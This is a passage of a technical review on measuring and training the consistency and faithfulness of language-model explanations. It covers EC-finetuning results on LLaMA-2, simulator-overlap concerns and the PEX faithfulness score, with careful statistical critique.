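Explanations can also come from an algorithm. A feature attribution ranks parts of the input by how much they influenced the output, and a verbalized attribution puts that ranking into a sentence. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, released in June 2026, compared verbalized attributions with self-explanations by measuring the gain from each.

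Three small models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, answered questions about Wikipedia passages. Some of the questions had no answer in the passage. The researchers made 1,204 pairs of questions, with both questions in a pair about the same passage, and used GPT-5 mini as the simulator. They obtained attributions by altering parts of the passage and recording how the model's output changed. They then used a template to state that the model mainly relied on a certain sentence, a certain word, or both. In another version, a language model rewrote the attribution more fluently.

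The table shows the gain in the percentage of answers that the simulator predicted exactly.

| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Sentence and word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Post-hoc explanation | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Fluent rewriting | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

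In the June study, chain of thought helped most, and post-hoc explanations helped much less than a quoted sentence. By contrast, the 2023 study by Chen and colleagues found that it made little difference whether the explanation came before or after the answer. Mayne and colleagues also got a different result, with short explanations written for the user helping more than the full reasoning of Qwen 3 models. But their study and the June study compared very different texts, since the Qwen 3 reasoning averaged 722 words and the June study's chains of thought only about 30.

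The large gains should be read cautiously because the simulator's prompts did not include the passage. An explanation that quotes or summarizes the passage gives the simulator facts that the explained model already had. In one example, the simulator had to predict the model's answer to a question about when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Without an explanation, it predicted 1890. With the chain of thought, which mentioned that the passage covers only an Office of Western Medicine, it correctly predicted "not answerable". The explanation gave it information about the passage, but not necessarily about how the model reasons. Asking a different question doesn't remove this form of leakage.

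The study's other tests help separate the two effects. For Llama 3, quoting a random sentence gained 4.5 points, compared with 16.9 for the most influential sentence. So the attribution did select useful material, though it may have been useful because it contained the answer to the next question. The gain from the influential sentence fell to 3.9 points when DeepSeek-R1 was the simulator, while the gain from chain of thought held up better, at 17.9 points.

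In another test, the researchers trained a smaller model, which could read the passages itself, to imitate each original model's answers, with or without that model's explanations as extra training material. Adding the influential sentences made almost no difference, but adding chains of thought raised the smaller model's agreement with Llama 3 by 15.3 points and with Mistral by 3.3. The chains of thought therefore seem to contain something useful beyond facts from the passage, though how much varies by model.

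The June study also included a swap test. Predictions were always most accurate with the model's own chain of thought, but they were only 0.4 to 5.0 points less accurate with another model's. As in the study by Mayne and colleagues, most of the benefit remained when the explanation came from a different model.

When the baseline is higher, an explanation may add nothing. *Would this change your answer?* tested three tools that describe a model's internal activity, using unexpected behaviour that the researchers found mostly in real conversations. In one case, 26 of 30 responses from Gemma 3 27B misstated what a piece of code does. Only one of 30 did after the researchers renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". Claude Opus 4.8 predicted whether edits like this would change the behaviour, and none of the tools made it more accurate than reading the conversation alone. The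 tools' output changed some predictions, but the new mistakes offset the corrections.

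## Explanation-consistency finetuning and its gains on the training datasets

Explanation-consistency finetuning, or EC-finetuning, trains a model on questions and answers that other language models generated to be consistent with an earlier explanation. Chen and colleagues applied it to LLaMA-2 13B, an open 13-billion-parameter model from Meta, and tested the finetuned model on the datasets used in training and on seven others.

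### How the training data are made

The method starts from a question and an explanation of its answer, and has three steps:

1. **Writing related questions.** GPT-4 reads the question and explanation and writes questions that a reader could answer from them. The prompt for StrategyQA asks for ten yes-or-no questions, each of which must make sense on its own.
2. **Answering them.** Claude-2 reads the original question, the explanation and one related question. If the explanation points to a single answer, Claude-2 writes out the reasoning and ends with "yes" or "no". If not, it answers "unknown".
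3. **Finetuning.** LLaMA-2 trains on the related questions, together with Claude-2's reasoning and answers.

Chen and colleagues used different models for the first two steps because language models tend to favour their own output. They don't report what happened to the questions marked "unknown", but they presumably dropped them, since those questions have no answer to learn.

One StrategyQA item asks whether mixed martial arts is "totally original from Roman Colosseum games". Its explanation lists facts about both, such as that they take place in enclosed spaces and have drawn crowds of tens of thousands. A related question is whether the Octagon, the enclosure used in mixed martial arts, is considerably smaller than the Colosseum. Claude-2 then has to decide whether the explanation answers this question. The explanation gives crowd sizes but no dimensions, so Claude-2 should answer "unknown",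 and the question would probably be discarded at this step.

The chopsticks example, also from the prompts, is a usable item. The original question is about Asian black bears, and the explanation is that they are omnivores and omnivores can use chopsticks. For the related question about pigs, the example answer shown to Claude-2 is that pigs are omnivores and omnivores can use chopsticks, so the answer is "yes". During finetuning, LLaMA-2 would learn to give this reply to the question about pigs. The prompt includes an instruction not to mention the original question or explanation, so the reply reads like an ordinary answer.

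EC-finetuning therefore tries to teach consistency only through its data, in which many items apply the same claim to different cases. The hope is that a model trained on enough of these items will learn to apply its own claims just as uniformly. Training never compares two of the model's answers or directly rewards the model for agreement between them.

The chopsticks example also shows that training on this data rewards agreement with the explanation even when the explanation is false. Claude-2 is instructed to stick to the explanation even if its claims are wrong. Replying that pigs can't use chopsticks because they have no hands would be true, but it would break the instructions.

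Claude-2 follows the same prompt when it acts as the simulator, where this instruction does no harm. The instruction is riskier in training data, because LLaMA-2 is trained to imitate the false answer. Not every false explanation causes this problem. In another worked example, the claim that buildings cannot tell time leads to the harmless conclusion that the White House cannot tell time.

The paper doesn't specify who wrote the starting explanations, which affects how often the real training data contain false answers. Few explanations are likely to be false if people wrote them, but many could be if LLaMA-2 did, since even after ordinary finetuning it got about a quarter of the StrategyQA questions and roughly half of the medical ones wrong.

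### What the baseline controls for

Chen and colleagues compared EC-finetuning with multitask finetuning, which trains LLaMA-2 on a mixture of the same datasets without the added questions. The comparison therefore controls for practice on the tasks. The baseline scores quoted in earlier sections, such as the 0 for the television explanation, come from the multitask-finetuned model, not the original LLaMA-2 released by Meta.

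The training questions came from StrategyQA (1,400 questions) and two datasets of medical exam questions, MedMCQA (2,500) and MedQA (2,498). MedQA counts as two datasets in the results because the researchers made two sets of related questions for it. The questions in MedQA-Sim are about diagnosis and treatment, like the originals, while those in MedQA-Diff are about medical facts derived from the originals.

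The researchers updated all of LLaMA-2's weights. They tried three learning rates, which set how far each training step changes the weights, and kept the one that led the model to best predict held-out explanations and answers. They did not use the consistency score to choose the rate, so the choice did not directly tune the model to that score.

The baseline doesn't control for the amount of training data or its source. If GPT-4 wrote ten related questions per item for every dataset, it produced almost 89,000 questions, counting MedQA twice. Even with the unknowns removed, the EC-finetuned model probably trained on several times as many examples as the baseline. It also trained on answers from Claude-2, a stronger model.

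This matters because Claude-2 was also the simulator. Suppose LLaMA-2 learns from Claude-2's answers that a dollar bill weighs about a gram. When a related question depends on that weight, LLaMA-2 will match Claude-2's prediction more often, even if it is no better at following its own explanations. The study lacks a stricter baseline in which Claude-2 answers the same added questions without seeing the explanations. Any advantage of EC-finetuning over that baseline would come from the agreement between the answers and the explanations.

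### Results on the four training datasets

The consistency score rose on all four datasets. The scores below are for test questions the model did not train on. The ranges in the last column are calculated from the standard errors in the preprint by Chen and colleagues, assuming the two models' errors are independent.

| Dataset | Baseline | EC-finetuning | Gain (points) | Relative gain | 95% range for the gain (points) |
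|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 76.0% | 83.8% | 7.8 | 10.3% | 6.0 to 9.6 |
| MedQA-Diff | 60.8% | 73.1% | 12.3 | 20.2% | 9.4 to 15.2 |
| MedQA-Sim | 62.0% | 65.0% | 3.0 | 4.8% | −0.3 to 6.3 |
| MedMCQA | 68.2% | 71.3% | 3.1 | 4.5% | 0.5 to 5.7 |

The gains on StrategyQA and MedQA-Diff are far too large to be due to chance. The MedMCQA gain is probably real but could be very small, and the MedQA-Sim gain could be due to chance. EC-finetuning removed about a third of the mismatches on each of StrategyQA and MedQA-Diff, but less than a tenth on each of the other two datasets.

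The paper's headline figure is a 10.0% relative improvement. This is the mean of the four relative gains:

$$\frac{10.3 + 20.2 + 4.8 + 4.5}{4} \approx 10.0$$

MedQA-Diff accounts for about half of the total relative gain. Without it, the mean relative gain would be 6.5%. The average absolute gain over all four datasets is about 6.6 percentage points.

Chen and colleagues take the large gain on MedQA-Diff as a sign that EC-finetuning also helps with related questions that differ more from the originals. Another possible reason is practice with a new kind of question. The original MedQA questions are about diagnosis and treatment, whereas the related questions in MedQA-Diff ask for medical facts. Only the EC-finetuned model trained on such fact questions. This could explain why the gain was biggest on MedQA-Diff and only 3 points on MedQA-Sim, where the baseline had already trained on similar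 questions. It can't easily explain the StrategyQA result, though, because both the original and the related questions in that dataset ask for a "yes" or "no".

Accuracy on the datasets' own questions rose slightly:

| Dataset | Baseline accuracy | Accuracy after EC-finetuning |
|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 73.1% | 74.4% |
| MedQA-Diff | 52.9% | 56.6% |
| MedQA-Sim | 53.1% | 55.1% |
| MedMCQA | 45.5% | 49.2% |

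The mean relative gain is 5.2%, or about 2.7 points. Each accuracy has a standard error of around 2 points, so none of the four changes is clearly larger than chance could explain. The results suggest that training on answers that follow false explanations didn't greatly harm accuracy. But they don't include accuracy on the related questions, where errors like the one about pigs would be easiest to find.

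Chen and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.001 between the gains in consistency and the gains in accuracy. They conclude that EC-finetuning improves consistency in a different way from ordinary finetuning. The published gains for the study's 11 datasets do give a correlation close to zero. But if the reported figure was calculated from those 11 pairs, the true correlation could be anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.6, a range too wide to support the conclusion.

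### Training on the model's own data

Chen and colleagues also tried a simpler version of the method, on StrategyQA only, in which LLaMA-2 13B generated the synthetic data without help from GPT-4 or Claude-2. Consistency rose by 4.4% in relative terms, compared with 10.3% in the main experiment, and accuracy fell by 5.4%. If the baseline was again 76.0%, consistency rose by about 3.3 points.

This smaller gain is in one respect better evidence for the method, because LLaMA-2 could not have improved here by picking up background knowledge from Claude-2. It suggests that a model can become somewhat more consistent by training on its own attempts to agree with an explanation. The difference between 4.4% and 10.3% may come from the stronger models' better questions, fewer reasoning errors or additional knowledge.

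The loss of accuracy is harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues describe it as a trade-off that relatively small models may face. One possible cause is that a weaker model makes more mistakes in the answers it writes and then trains on them, but the paper doesn't test this. It also doesn't state whether the 5.4% is relative or in percentage points.

### Two ways to become more consistent

In the sparrow example, narrowing the explanation or changing the answer about penguins would remove the conflict. Chen and colleagues found an example of each kind of change after EC-finetuning.

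In the television example, the score rose from 0 to 0.74. The EC-finetuned model made a specific claim about *The Flash* instead of giving the general rule about when shows end.

In the other example, the explanation stayed almost the same. The question was whether the superhero film *Age of Ultron* comes after *Winter Soldier*, from the same series. Both models' explanations gave the release years as 2014 for *Winter Soldier* and 2015 for *Age of Ultron*, and differed only in that the EC-finetuned model used the films' full titles. Its score was still 0.95, compared with 0.06 for the baseline. Chen and colleagues attribute the increase to the model answering the related questions differently.

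A score of 0.06 is far below the 50% expected from random guessing, so the baseline model must have been systematically wrong. For example, it might have answered "no" to nearly every question for which the explanation implied "yes".

The full titles may also have contributed to the higher score. If GPT-4 wrote the related questions from each model's own explanation, the questions for the EC-finetuned model probably used the full titles too, and a model might identify "Captain America: The Winter Soldier" more reliably than "winter soldier".

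The answer also changes in a medical example from the paper. The first question is whether profound hypotension (very low blood pressure) can leave the heart muscle short of oxygen. The explanation defines hypotension as a systolic pressure below 90 mmHg and adds that the heart muscle needs at least 20 mmHg to work properly. The related question is whether this oxygen shortage could happen to a patient with a systolic pressure of 50 mmHg. The model answers "no" without EC-finetuning and "yes" with it, and Chen and colleagues count "yes" as the consistent answer. A reader could defend either answer, because 50 is well below 90, which suggests "yes", but also well above the stated minimum of 20, which suggests "no".

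When finetuning makes an explanation more careful, readers can predict the model's behaviour more accurately, though the behaviour itself stays the same. When finetuning changes an answer instead, the new answer can be wrong if the explanation was false, as with the claim about omnivores. It also remains unclear whether the explanation describes how the model reached its first answer, since the explanation may be the same as before.

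Chen and colleagues give only individual examples, so the share of the gain from each kind of change is unknown. Researchers could estimate it by scoring each model's answers against both its own explanations and the other model's. If the EC-finetuned model's answers fitted the baseline's explanations better than the baseline's own answers did, changed answers would account for at least part of the gain.

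In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B write rules describing how it handles certain types of request, such as requests that encourage discrimination. They trained it in two separate ways, changing either the rules to fit its behaviour or its behaviour to fit the rules. Gemini 2.5 Flash then predicted whether the model would refuse new borderline requests, with and without seeing the rules. Training the rules raised NSG from −0.09 to 0.81, whereas training the behaviour lowered it to −0.29.

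Pres and colleagues think the result was negative because behaviour training does little to improve the model's description of itself. The rules can stay vague, and different models may interpret a vague rule differently, so the model's behaviour may satisfy the judge used in training without becoming easier for another reader to predict. The task is different from question answering, so the result doesn't show which change mattered more in EC-finetuning, but it does show that which change is made can determine whether the explanations help a reader at all.

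### Evidence from newer models

LLaMA-2 dates from 2023 and is small by 2026 standards. Chen and colleagues list its size as a limitation, explaining that they lacked the computing resources to test models with more than 13 billion parameters. No one appears to have published a replication of EC-finetuning on a newer or larger model.

A stronger model might have less to gain. In the 2023 study, GPT-4 scored between 81% and 84% on StrategyQA without EC-finetuning, about the same as LLaMA-2 scored with it. The comparison is rough because people made the predictions for GPT-4, while Claude-2 made them for LLaMA-2.

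The closest later work is *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026), which names EC-finetuning as one of the two methods most similar to its own. Hase and Potts trained models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to write reasoning from which a simulator can predict the models' answers to related questions. On varied related questions written by a language model, training raised the simulator's accuracy by only about 2 points. This isn't directly comparable with the gains for LLaMA-2, because they kept only questions on which the simulator and the explained model disagreed about the correct answer.

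Hase and Potts also measured how well a simulator predicts from the model's first answer alone, which the EC-finetuning study did not. Those predictions also improved on two of the four datasets, and they conclude that the gains there came from changes in the model's answers, not its reasoning. Without a similar measurement for LLaMA-2, some of the gain from EC-finetuning could also come from answers that are easier to predict regardless of the explanation.

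## Whether the gains carry over to unseen datasets

EC-finetuning raised the consistency score by an average of 6.6 points on the datasets that supplied its training data. If LLaMA-2 learned in general to answer consistently with its explanations, the score should also rise on datasets it never trained on. Chen and colleagues tested this on seven such datasets. BoolQ, Natural Questions (NQ) and MS MARCO cover general facts, OpenBookQA (OBQA) covers common sense, and ARC-Easy covers school science. The two medical datasets are PubMedQA, on biomedical research, and the medical questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style test.

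GPT-4 wrote two sets of test questions for each dataset, one of related questions and one of exact paraphrases of the originals. The baseline in the table is again LLaMA-2 after ordinary multitask finetuning. The brackets show 95% ranges, calculated from the standard errors in the preprint by Chen and colleagues.

| Dataset | Related questions, before → after | Gain (points) | Paraphrases, before → after | Gain (points) |
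|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 72.2% → 75.1% | 2.9 (0.1 to 5.7) | 73.9% → 72.3% | −1.6 (−4.9 to 1.7) |
| NQ | 73.1% → 76.1% | 3.0 (0.1 to 5.9) | 74.0% → 74.2% | 0.2 (−3.0 to 3.4) |
| MS MARCO | 79.0% → 81.7% | 2.7 (0.1 to 5.3) | 72.2% → 77.6% | 5.4 (2.1 to 8.7) |
| OBQA | 77.4% → 80.3% | 2.9 (0.4 to 5.4) | 74.5% → 74.6% | 0.1 (−3.1 to 3.3) |
| MMLU-Medical | 73.7% → 77.4% | 3.7 (1.1 to 6.3) | 73.9% → 80.0% | 6.1 (3.1 to 9.1) |
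| PubMedQA | 79.5% → 84.0% | 4.5 (1.9 to 7.1) | 70.2% → 81.9% | 11.7 (8.2 to 15.2) |
| ARC-Easy | 77.5% → 80.7% | 3.2 (0.8 to 5.6) | 77.1% → 79.0% | 1.9 (−1.3 to 5.1) |
| Average | 76.1% → 79.4% | 3.3 (2.3 to 4.3) | 73.7% → 77.1% | 3.4 (2.2 to 4.6) |

The paper's headline figure for unseen datasets is a 4.5% relative improvement. It doesn't spell out the calculation, but the figure matches the mean relative gain over both types of question, which is 4.3% for related questions and 4.7% for paraphrases:

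$$\frac{4.3 + 4.7}{2} = 4.5$$

On related questions, the gain in percentage points is about half that on the training datasets. The share of mismatches fell from 23.9% to 20.6%, so EC-finetuning removed about one mismatch in seven.

Both versions of the paper claim an improvement on every dataset for both types of question. This is true for related questions but not for paraphrases, where the BoolQ score fell from 73.9% to 72.3%. That drop is small enough to be chance. More importantly, the NQ and OBQA scores on paraphrases barely moved, and only MS MARCO and the two medical datasets show a clear gain on paraphrases.

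### How firm the gains are

On related questions, the gains for BoolQ, NQ and MS MARCO are each only about two standard errors, so their ranges start just above zero. None of the three would be convincing alone, but the seven datasets together are much stronger evidence, because all seven gains are positive and the errors partly cancel in the average. The average gain is 3.3 points with a standard error of about 0.5, which puts it more than six standard errors above zero.

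These calculations assume that the baseline's errors are independent of the finetuned model's. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the general formula for the standard error of a difference between two models:

$$SE_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\rho\, SE_A\, SE_B}$$

Here $SE_A$ and $SE_B$ are the standard errors of the two scores, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the models' scores on the same questions. The ranges in the table are calculated with $\rho = 0$, which gives a standard error of 1.4 points for BoolQ. If $\rho$ were 0.5, the standard error would be 1.0, and the same gain would be almost three standard errors instead of two. A positive correlation is likely, since the same questions tend to be hard for different models and these two started from the same weights. Calculating $\rho$ would require the scores for individual questions, but the paper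 gives only averages.

Another kind of dependence could make the ranges too narrow. GPT-4 presumably wrote several related questions for each explanation, as it did for the training data, and one bad explanation can affect the results on all of them. Miller recommends treating related questions as a cluster. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, this tripled the standard error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) likewise resamples each question together with its paraphrases, because paraphrases of one question aren't independent. Chen and colleagues don't say whether their standard errors account for this dependence.

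If the true standard errors were twice as large as those in the table, no single dataset would show a clear gain on related questions, but the average gain would still be more than three times its standard error. The average gain is therefore well supported even under fairly pessimistic assumptions. The differences between datasets deserve little weight, at least on related questions.

However, adding more questions or datasets can't remove the error that comes from variation between training runs. All seven gains compare the same finetuned model with the same baseline, so a lucky training run would raise all seven scores at once. The paper doesn't report repeating the training with a different random seed. Hase and Potts averaged their results over five seeds and resampled both seeds and test questions in their significance tests.

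All the scores also depend on one simulator, Claude-2. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, estimated how much a similar choice matters when language models judge the safety of other models' responses. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average rating, and disagreements between judges about particular items accounted for another 16.7%. Ordinary confidence intervals omit this variance, and they become more misleading as a test grows, because they narrow while the omitted variance stays the same.

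*Would this change your answer?* found that training can even help with one simulator and hurt with another. The study attributes this to the trained models' confident, specific predictions about their own behaviour, which were often wrong and misled the stronger simulators. The 3.3-point gain is therefore well supported for these two models and Claude-2, but how much another simulator would gain is unknown.

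### Larger gains on medical questions

Three of the four training datasets were medical, as were two of the seven unseen ones. Those two unseen datasets had the largest gains on both types of question.

| Unseen datasets | Average gain on related questions (points) | Average gain on paraphrases (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Two medical | 4.1 (2.2 to 6.0) | 8.9 (6.6 to 11.2) |
| Five others | 2.9 (1.8 to 4.1) | 1.2 (−0.3 to 2.7) |

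On related questions, the medical datasets are ahead by about 1.2 points, a difference that chance could easily produce. The gain is clear on the five other datasets alone, which is the study's best evidence that EC-finetuning carries over to new subjects.

On paraphrases, the seven datasets gain an average of 3.4 points, or 23.8 in total. The two medical datasets account for 17.8 of those points and MS MARCO for 5.4, which leaves 0.6 for the other four combined. The average therefore describes almost none of the datasets. Outside medicine, the results don't show that EC-finetuning generally makes a model's answers more stable when someone rewords a question.

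The medical gains may come from the EC-finetuned model's extra training on synthetic medical questions. That training might have taught the model more medicine, or made its answers to medical questions steadier without making them more accurate. The accuracy scores fit the second explanation better. On PubMedQA, the score on paraphrases rose by 11.7 points and accuracy by 1.8. On MMLU-Medical, paraphrase consistency rose by 6.1 points while accuracy fell by 2.7. Chance could explain both changes in accuracy.

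### What stayed the same between training and testing

Chen and colleagues call all seven datasets out-of-distribution, but by their own list of subjects and skills, four of them test only subjects and skills that the training data covered. BoolQ, NQ and MS MARCO test general facts, and MMLU-Medical tests medical facts. Of the other three, OBQA adds common sense, PubMedQA adds reasoning about quantities, and ARC-Easy adds a new subject, science.

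The gains from EC-finetuning LLaMA-2 were not noticeably smaller on the three datasets with a new subject or skill. On related questions, those three gained 3.5 points on average, compared with 3.1 for the other four. Without PubMedQA, which is also medical, the average for OBQA and ARC-Easy is still about 3 points, with a range of 1.3 to 4.8. This suggests that finetuning did more than teach the model to handle familiar material.

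The researchers converted all seven datasets to yes-or-no questions, for what they call a cleaner evaluation, so the question format stayed the same throughout the test. StrategyQA already had this format, and if GPT-4 wrote ten questions for each of its 1,400 training items, the EC-finetuned model saw up to 14,000 yes-or-no questions that the baseline did not. The results can't show whether the gain would carry over to four-option multiple-choice questions or requests for advice.

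GPT-4 wrote the related questions for both training and testing, using procedures the preprint describes as similar. The worked examples in GPT-4's prompt tend to apply a general claim to a new case, such as another building or comedy. If GPT-4 followed them, the EC-finetuned model was trained on thousands of such questions and then tested on more of them, with new subject matter. People reading an explanation might ask about exceptions, combine two claims or leave out the key term. Nobody has tested whether the gain extends to questions like these.

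If GPT-4 wrote the test questions from each model's own explanation, as in the 2023 study by Chen and colleagues, some of the gain could also come from narrower explanations that led to easier questions.

### When the simulator also wrote the training answers

LLaMA-2 may have learned habits of reasoning from Claude-2's training answers, as well as facts such as the weight of a dollar bill. Any such habits could also make its answers easier for Claude-2 to predict as the simulator.

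A worked example in Claude-2's prompt shows how this could happen. The explanation is that The Hague is a city in the Netherlands and that the Netherlands borders the North Sea. The related question is whether Amsterdam is near the North Sea, and the example answer is "yes", because Amsterdam is in the Netherlands. The conclusion is roughly true, but it doesn't follow. By the same reasoning Maastricht, close to the Belgian and German borders, would be near the sea too. The habit of accepting loose inferences could raise the score as follows:

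1. Claude-2 copies the worked example and writes training answers that rest on similar loose inferences.
2. LLaMA-2 trains on these answers and starts to reason the same way.
3. In the test, Claude-2 reads an explanation that loosely suggests "yes" to a new question, and predicts "yes".
4. LLaMA-2 makes the same loose inference when it answers the question, and the score records a match.

A careful person would have marked the question as unpredictable, so the extra match is worth nothing to a human reader.

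Even a fairly small effect could account for the whole average gain of 3.3 points on related questions. Suppose explanations leave the answer open for 20% of the questions that count towards the score, and LLaMA-2 agrees with Claude-2 on half of these before finetuning. If agreement on them rose to about two thirds, the total score would rise by 3.3 points. The 20% is illustrative but plausible, since human annotators gave different answers in about a quarter of their comparisons.

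In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied a similar problem in the grading of chatbot responses. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each respond to 30,000 prompts, and finetuned small models on the responses, one "student" for each writer. The writers then judged the students against each other. Favouritism was measured by comparing the win rate a judge gave its own student with the average of the win rates that student received from both judges in a pair. When GPT-4o was paired with Gemini, the judges gave their own students win rates that were higher than this average, by a mean of 23.6% for Mistral 7B students and 27.9% for Qwen 2.5 14B students. But there was almost no favouritism between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3.

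Several of their findings suggest that EC-finetuning is at risk of this favouritism. It was strongest when the writer and the judge were the same model, grew with the share of synthetic data in the training mix, and was greatest for the smallest students. Finetuning on the writer's responses, as EC-finetuning does, produced far more favouritism (23.6%) than training on the writer's preferences between responses (5.2%).

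Those judges, however, were choosing the response they preferred, and removing a student's style or formatting often reduced the favouritism. In the consistency test, Claude-2 predicted LLaMA-2's "yes" or "no" answers rather than rating them, and the score depended on whether the predictions were correct. Liking an explanation's style can't make a prediction correct, though a familiar style might make the explanation easier for Claude-2 to interpret correctly. Li and colleagues also found the least favouritism on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematical ones. Their results make it plausible that the overlap inflated the gain, but they don't indicate by how much.

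Researchers could settle most of this by scoring both models again with a different simulator, one that contributed nothing to the training data and predicts answers from explanations about as well as Claude-2. If the gain stayed near 3.3 points, it would not come merely from LLaMA-2 imitating Claude-2. An even clearer test would train a second version of LLaMA-2 on another model's answers, then use both that model and Claude-2 to simulate both versions. A gain that appeared only when the same model wrote the training answers and acted as the simulator would be an artefact.

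Language models from different developers still share some habits and mistakes, so human readers are the safest control. They could repeat just part of the test. With one related question per explanation, about 2,500 predictions for each model would give an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 3.3 points. At one minute per prediction, that is about 83 hours of work for the two models combined. The existing check compared Claude-2 with people on only 100 questions, and the paper doesn't report agreement separately for the two models. Lower agreement on the EC-finetuned model's explanations than on the baseline's would be a warning sign.

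The version of the method in which LLaMA-2 generated its own training data avoids the overlap, but Chen and colleagues report results for it only on StrategyQA. All of the study's results on unseen data are therefore subject to the overlap.

### Accuracy, and whether consistency signals a correct answer

Average accuracy on the seven datasets rose from 66.5% to 68.8%, but the average hides a split.

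| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 56.1% | 62.9% | +6.8 |
| NQ | 60.8% | 68.8% | +8.0 |
| MS MARCO | 60.0% | 68.7% | +8.7 |
| PubMedQA | 59.3% | 61.1% | +1.8 |
| OBQA | 78.9% | 74.9% | −4.0 |
| MMLU-Medical | 71.4% | 68.7% | −2.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 79.2% | 76.3% | −2.9 |

Accuracy rose by 7 to 9 points on the three datasets of general facts, where the baseline had done little better than guessing. It fell on OBQA, MMLU-Medical and ARC-Easy, where the baseline had been most accurate. Each fall is less than two standard errors and could be chance, though chance is a less likely explanation for all three. The paper describes the overall result as a modest improvement in accuracy, which is true of the average, but accuracy fell on almost half of the datasets.

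Consistency on related questions rose by 2.9 to 3.7 points on the three datasets where accuracy fell, so better accuracy on the original questions can't explain the gains there.

Chen and colleagues also compared explanations of correct answers with explanations of incorrect ones. In the paper's text, consistency rose by 5.7% in relative terms for correct answers and by 1.2% for incorrect ones. The averages in the accompanying table are 5.8% and 0.8%. The preprint and the published version list the per-dataset results under different datasets, so only the averages are usable.

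The researchers suggest that the model makes mistakes on questions beyond its ability, where it may invent inconsistent claims regardless of its training. The figures could also partly reflect a change in which questions fall into each group. Finetuning changed many of the model's answers, and the paper doesn't specify whether "correct" refers to the baseline's answer, the finetuned model's or both. Taken at face value, the result is bad for users, who most need a reliable explanation when the answer is wrong. An explanation that accurately predicted the model's other mistakes could help them notice the problem.

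The score could also be used as a warning that a model's original answer may be wrong, if the model contradicts its explanation on related questions. Across the questions in each dataset, the correlation between consistency and accuracy averaged 0.099 before EC-finetuning and 0.185 afterwards. Chen and colleagues conclude that inconsistent explanations suggest wrong predictions, and that developers might use consistency to adjust how much confidence to place in an answer.

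With about 500 questions per dataset, both averages are clearly above zero, and the increase is probably real too. But a correlation of 0.185 means that consistency accounts for only about 3% of the variation in accuracy. At an overall accuracy of 69%, and assuming a roughly linear relationship, answers would be right about 77% of the time when their consistency is one standard deviation above average and about 60% of the time when it is one below. That difference could help someone decide which of a thousand answers to check first, but consistency is weak evidence about any single answer. Measuring it also takes much more computation, because the model has to answer several more questions for every answer being checked.

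After EC-finetuning, the correlation ranged from 0.04 on PubMedQA to 0.30 on NQ. The second lowest value was 0.07 on MMLU-Medical, and neither that nor the PubMedQA value is clearly different from zero. EC-finetuning raised consistency the most on the medical questions, but a consistent explanation there was almost no sign that the answer was correct.

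## Other training methods and whether they made explanations more faithful

EC-finetuning trains LLaMA-2 on examples of consistent answers, but it never scores the model's own explanations. Other methods train a model on text it generates itself. Some reward an explanation for supporting the answer it came with, and others for helping a reader predict what the model will do when the question changes. Several of the researchers behind these methods also claim that training made explanations more faithful, which Chen and colleagues did not claim. The strength of that claim depends on how they measured faithfulness and what they kept out of training.

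### Rewarding explanations that support their own answer

GPT-4 can explain why a hotel review is genuine by pointing to its very positive language, and can give the same reason if told the review is fake. Zhao and Daumé (2025), in *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness*, argue that an explanation that supports an answer and its opposite equally well can't be the reason for choosing either. They therefore treat support for the chosen answer as a necessary condition for faithfulness.

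Their prediction-explanation (PEX) score measures this support by the change in the model's own confidence:

$$\text{PEX} = \log\frac{M(a \mid q, e)}{M(\neg a \mid q, e)} - \log\frac{M(a \mid q)}{M(\neg a \mid q)}$$

Here $M(a \mid q)$ is the probability the model assigns to its answer $a$ given only the question $q$, $M(a \mid q, e)$ is the probability given the explanation $e$ as well, and $\neg a$ is the opposite answer. Each logarithm is a log-odds, so the score is the log-odds of the answer with the explanation minus the log-odds without it. The score is positive if the explanation makes the model more confident in its answer.

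PEX doesn't use related questions. The explanation "All birds can fly" would presumably make a model more confident that sparrows can fly, so it would get a good PEX score no matter how the model answered a question about penguins.

Zhao and Daumé tested Mistral 7B, Llama-2 13B and Yi-1.5 9B on hotel reviews from TripAdvisor and product reviews from Amazon. The models had to classify each review as truthful or deceptive. They initially performed close to chance, so the researchers first finetuned them on the task. After finetuning, explanations scored below zero 85.6% of the time for Mistral, 75.4% for Llama-2 and 61.7% for Yi-1.5. Zhao and Daumé call these explanations inconsistent and conclude that they are also unfaithful.

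A negative score doesn't mean that the explanation favours the opposite answer. Suppose a model is 90% confident in its answer from the review alone, and 60% confident after reading its explanation:

$$\log\frac{0.6}{0.4} - \log\frac{0.9}{0.1} \approx 0.41 - 2.20 \approx -1.8$$

The explanation has weakened the model's confidence, but the model still favours the answer. When a model starts out nearly certain, even a tiny loss of confidence produces a low score; a fall from 99.9% to 99% scores −2.3. This could matter here because finetuning often makes classifiers very confident. The finetuning also taught the models to answer from the review alone, whereas the "after" probability comes from a prompt with an added analysis section, so some of the lost confidence may come from the unfamiliar prompt. Scoring an empty or irrelevant analysis would show how much of the loss the prompt causes.

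The score also depends on the wording of the prompt. Zhao and Daumé scored the explanations with three versions of the prompt, and the rank correlations between versions mostly lay between 0.3 and 0.6. They describe the score as relatively robust, but a correlation of 0.4 on their measure means that two versions order only about 70% of pairs of explanations the same way.

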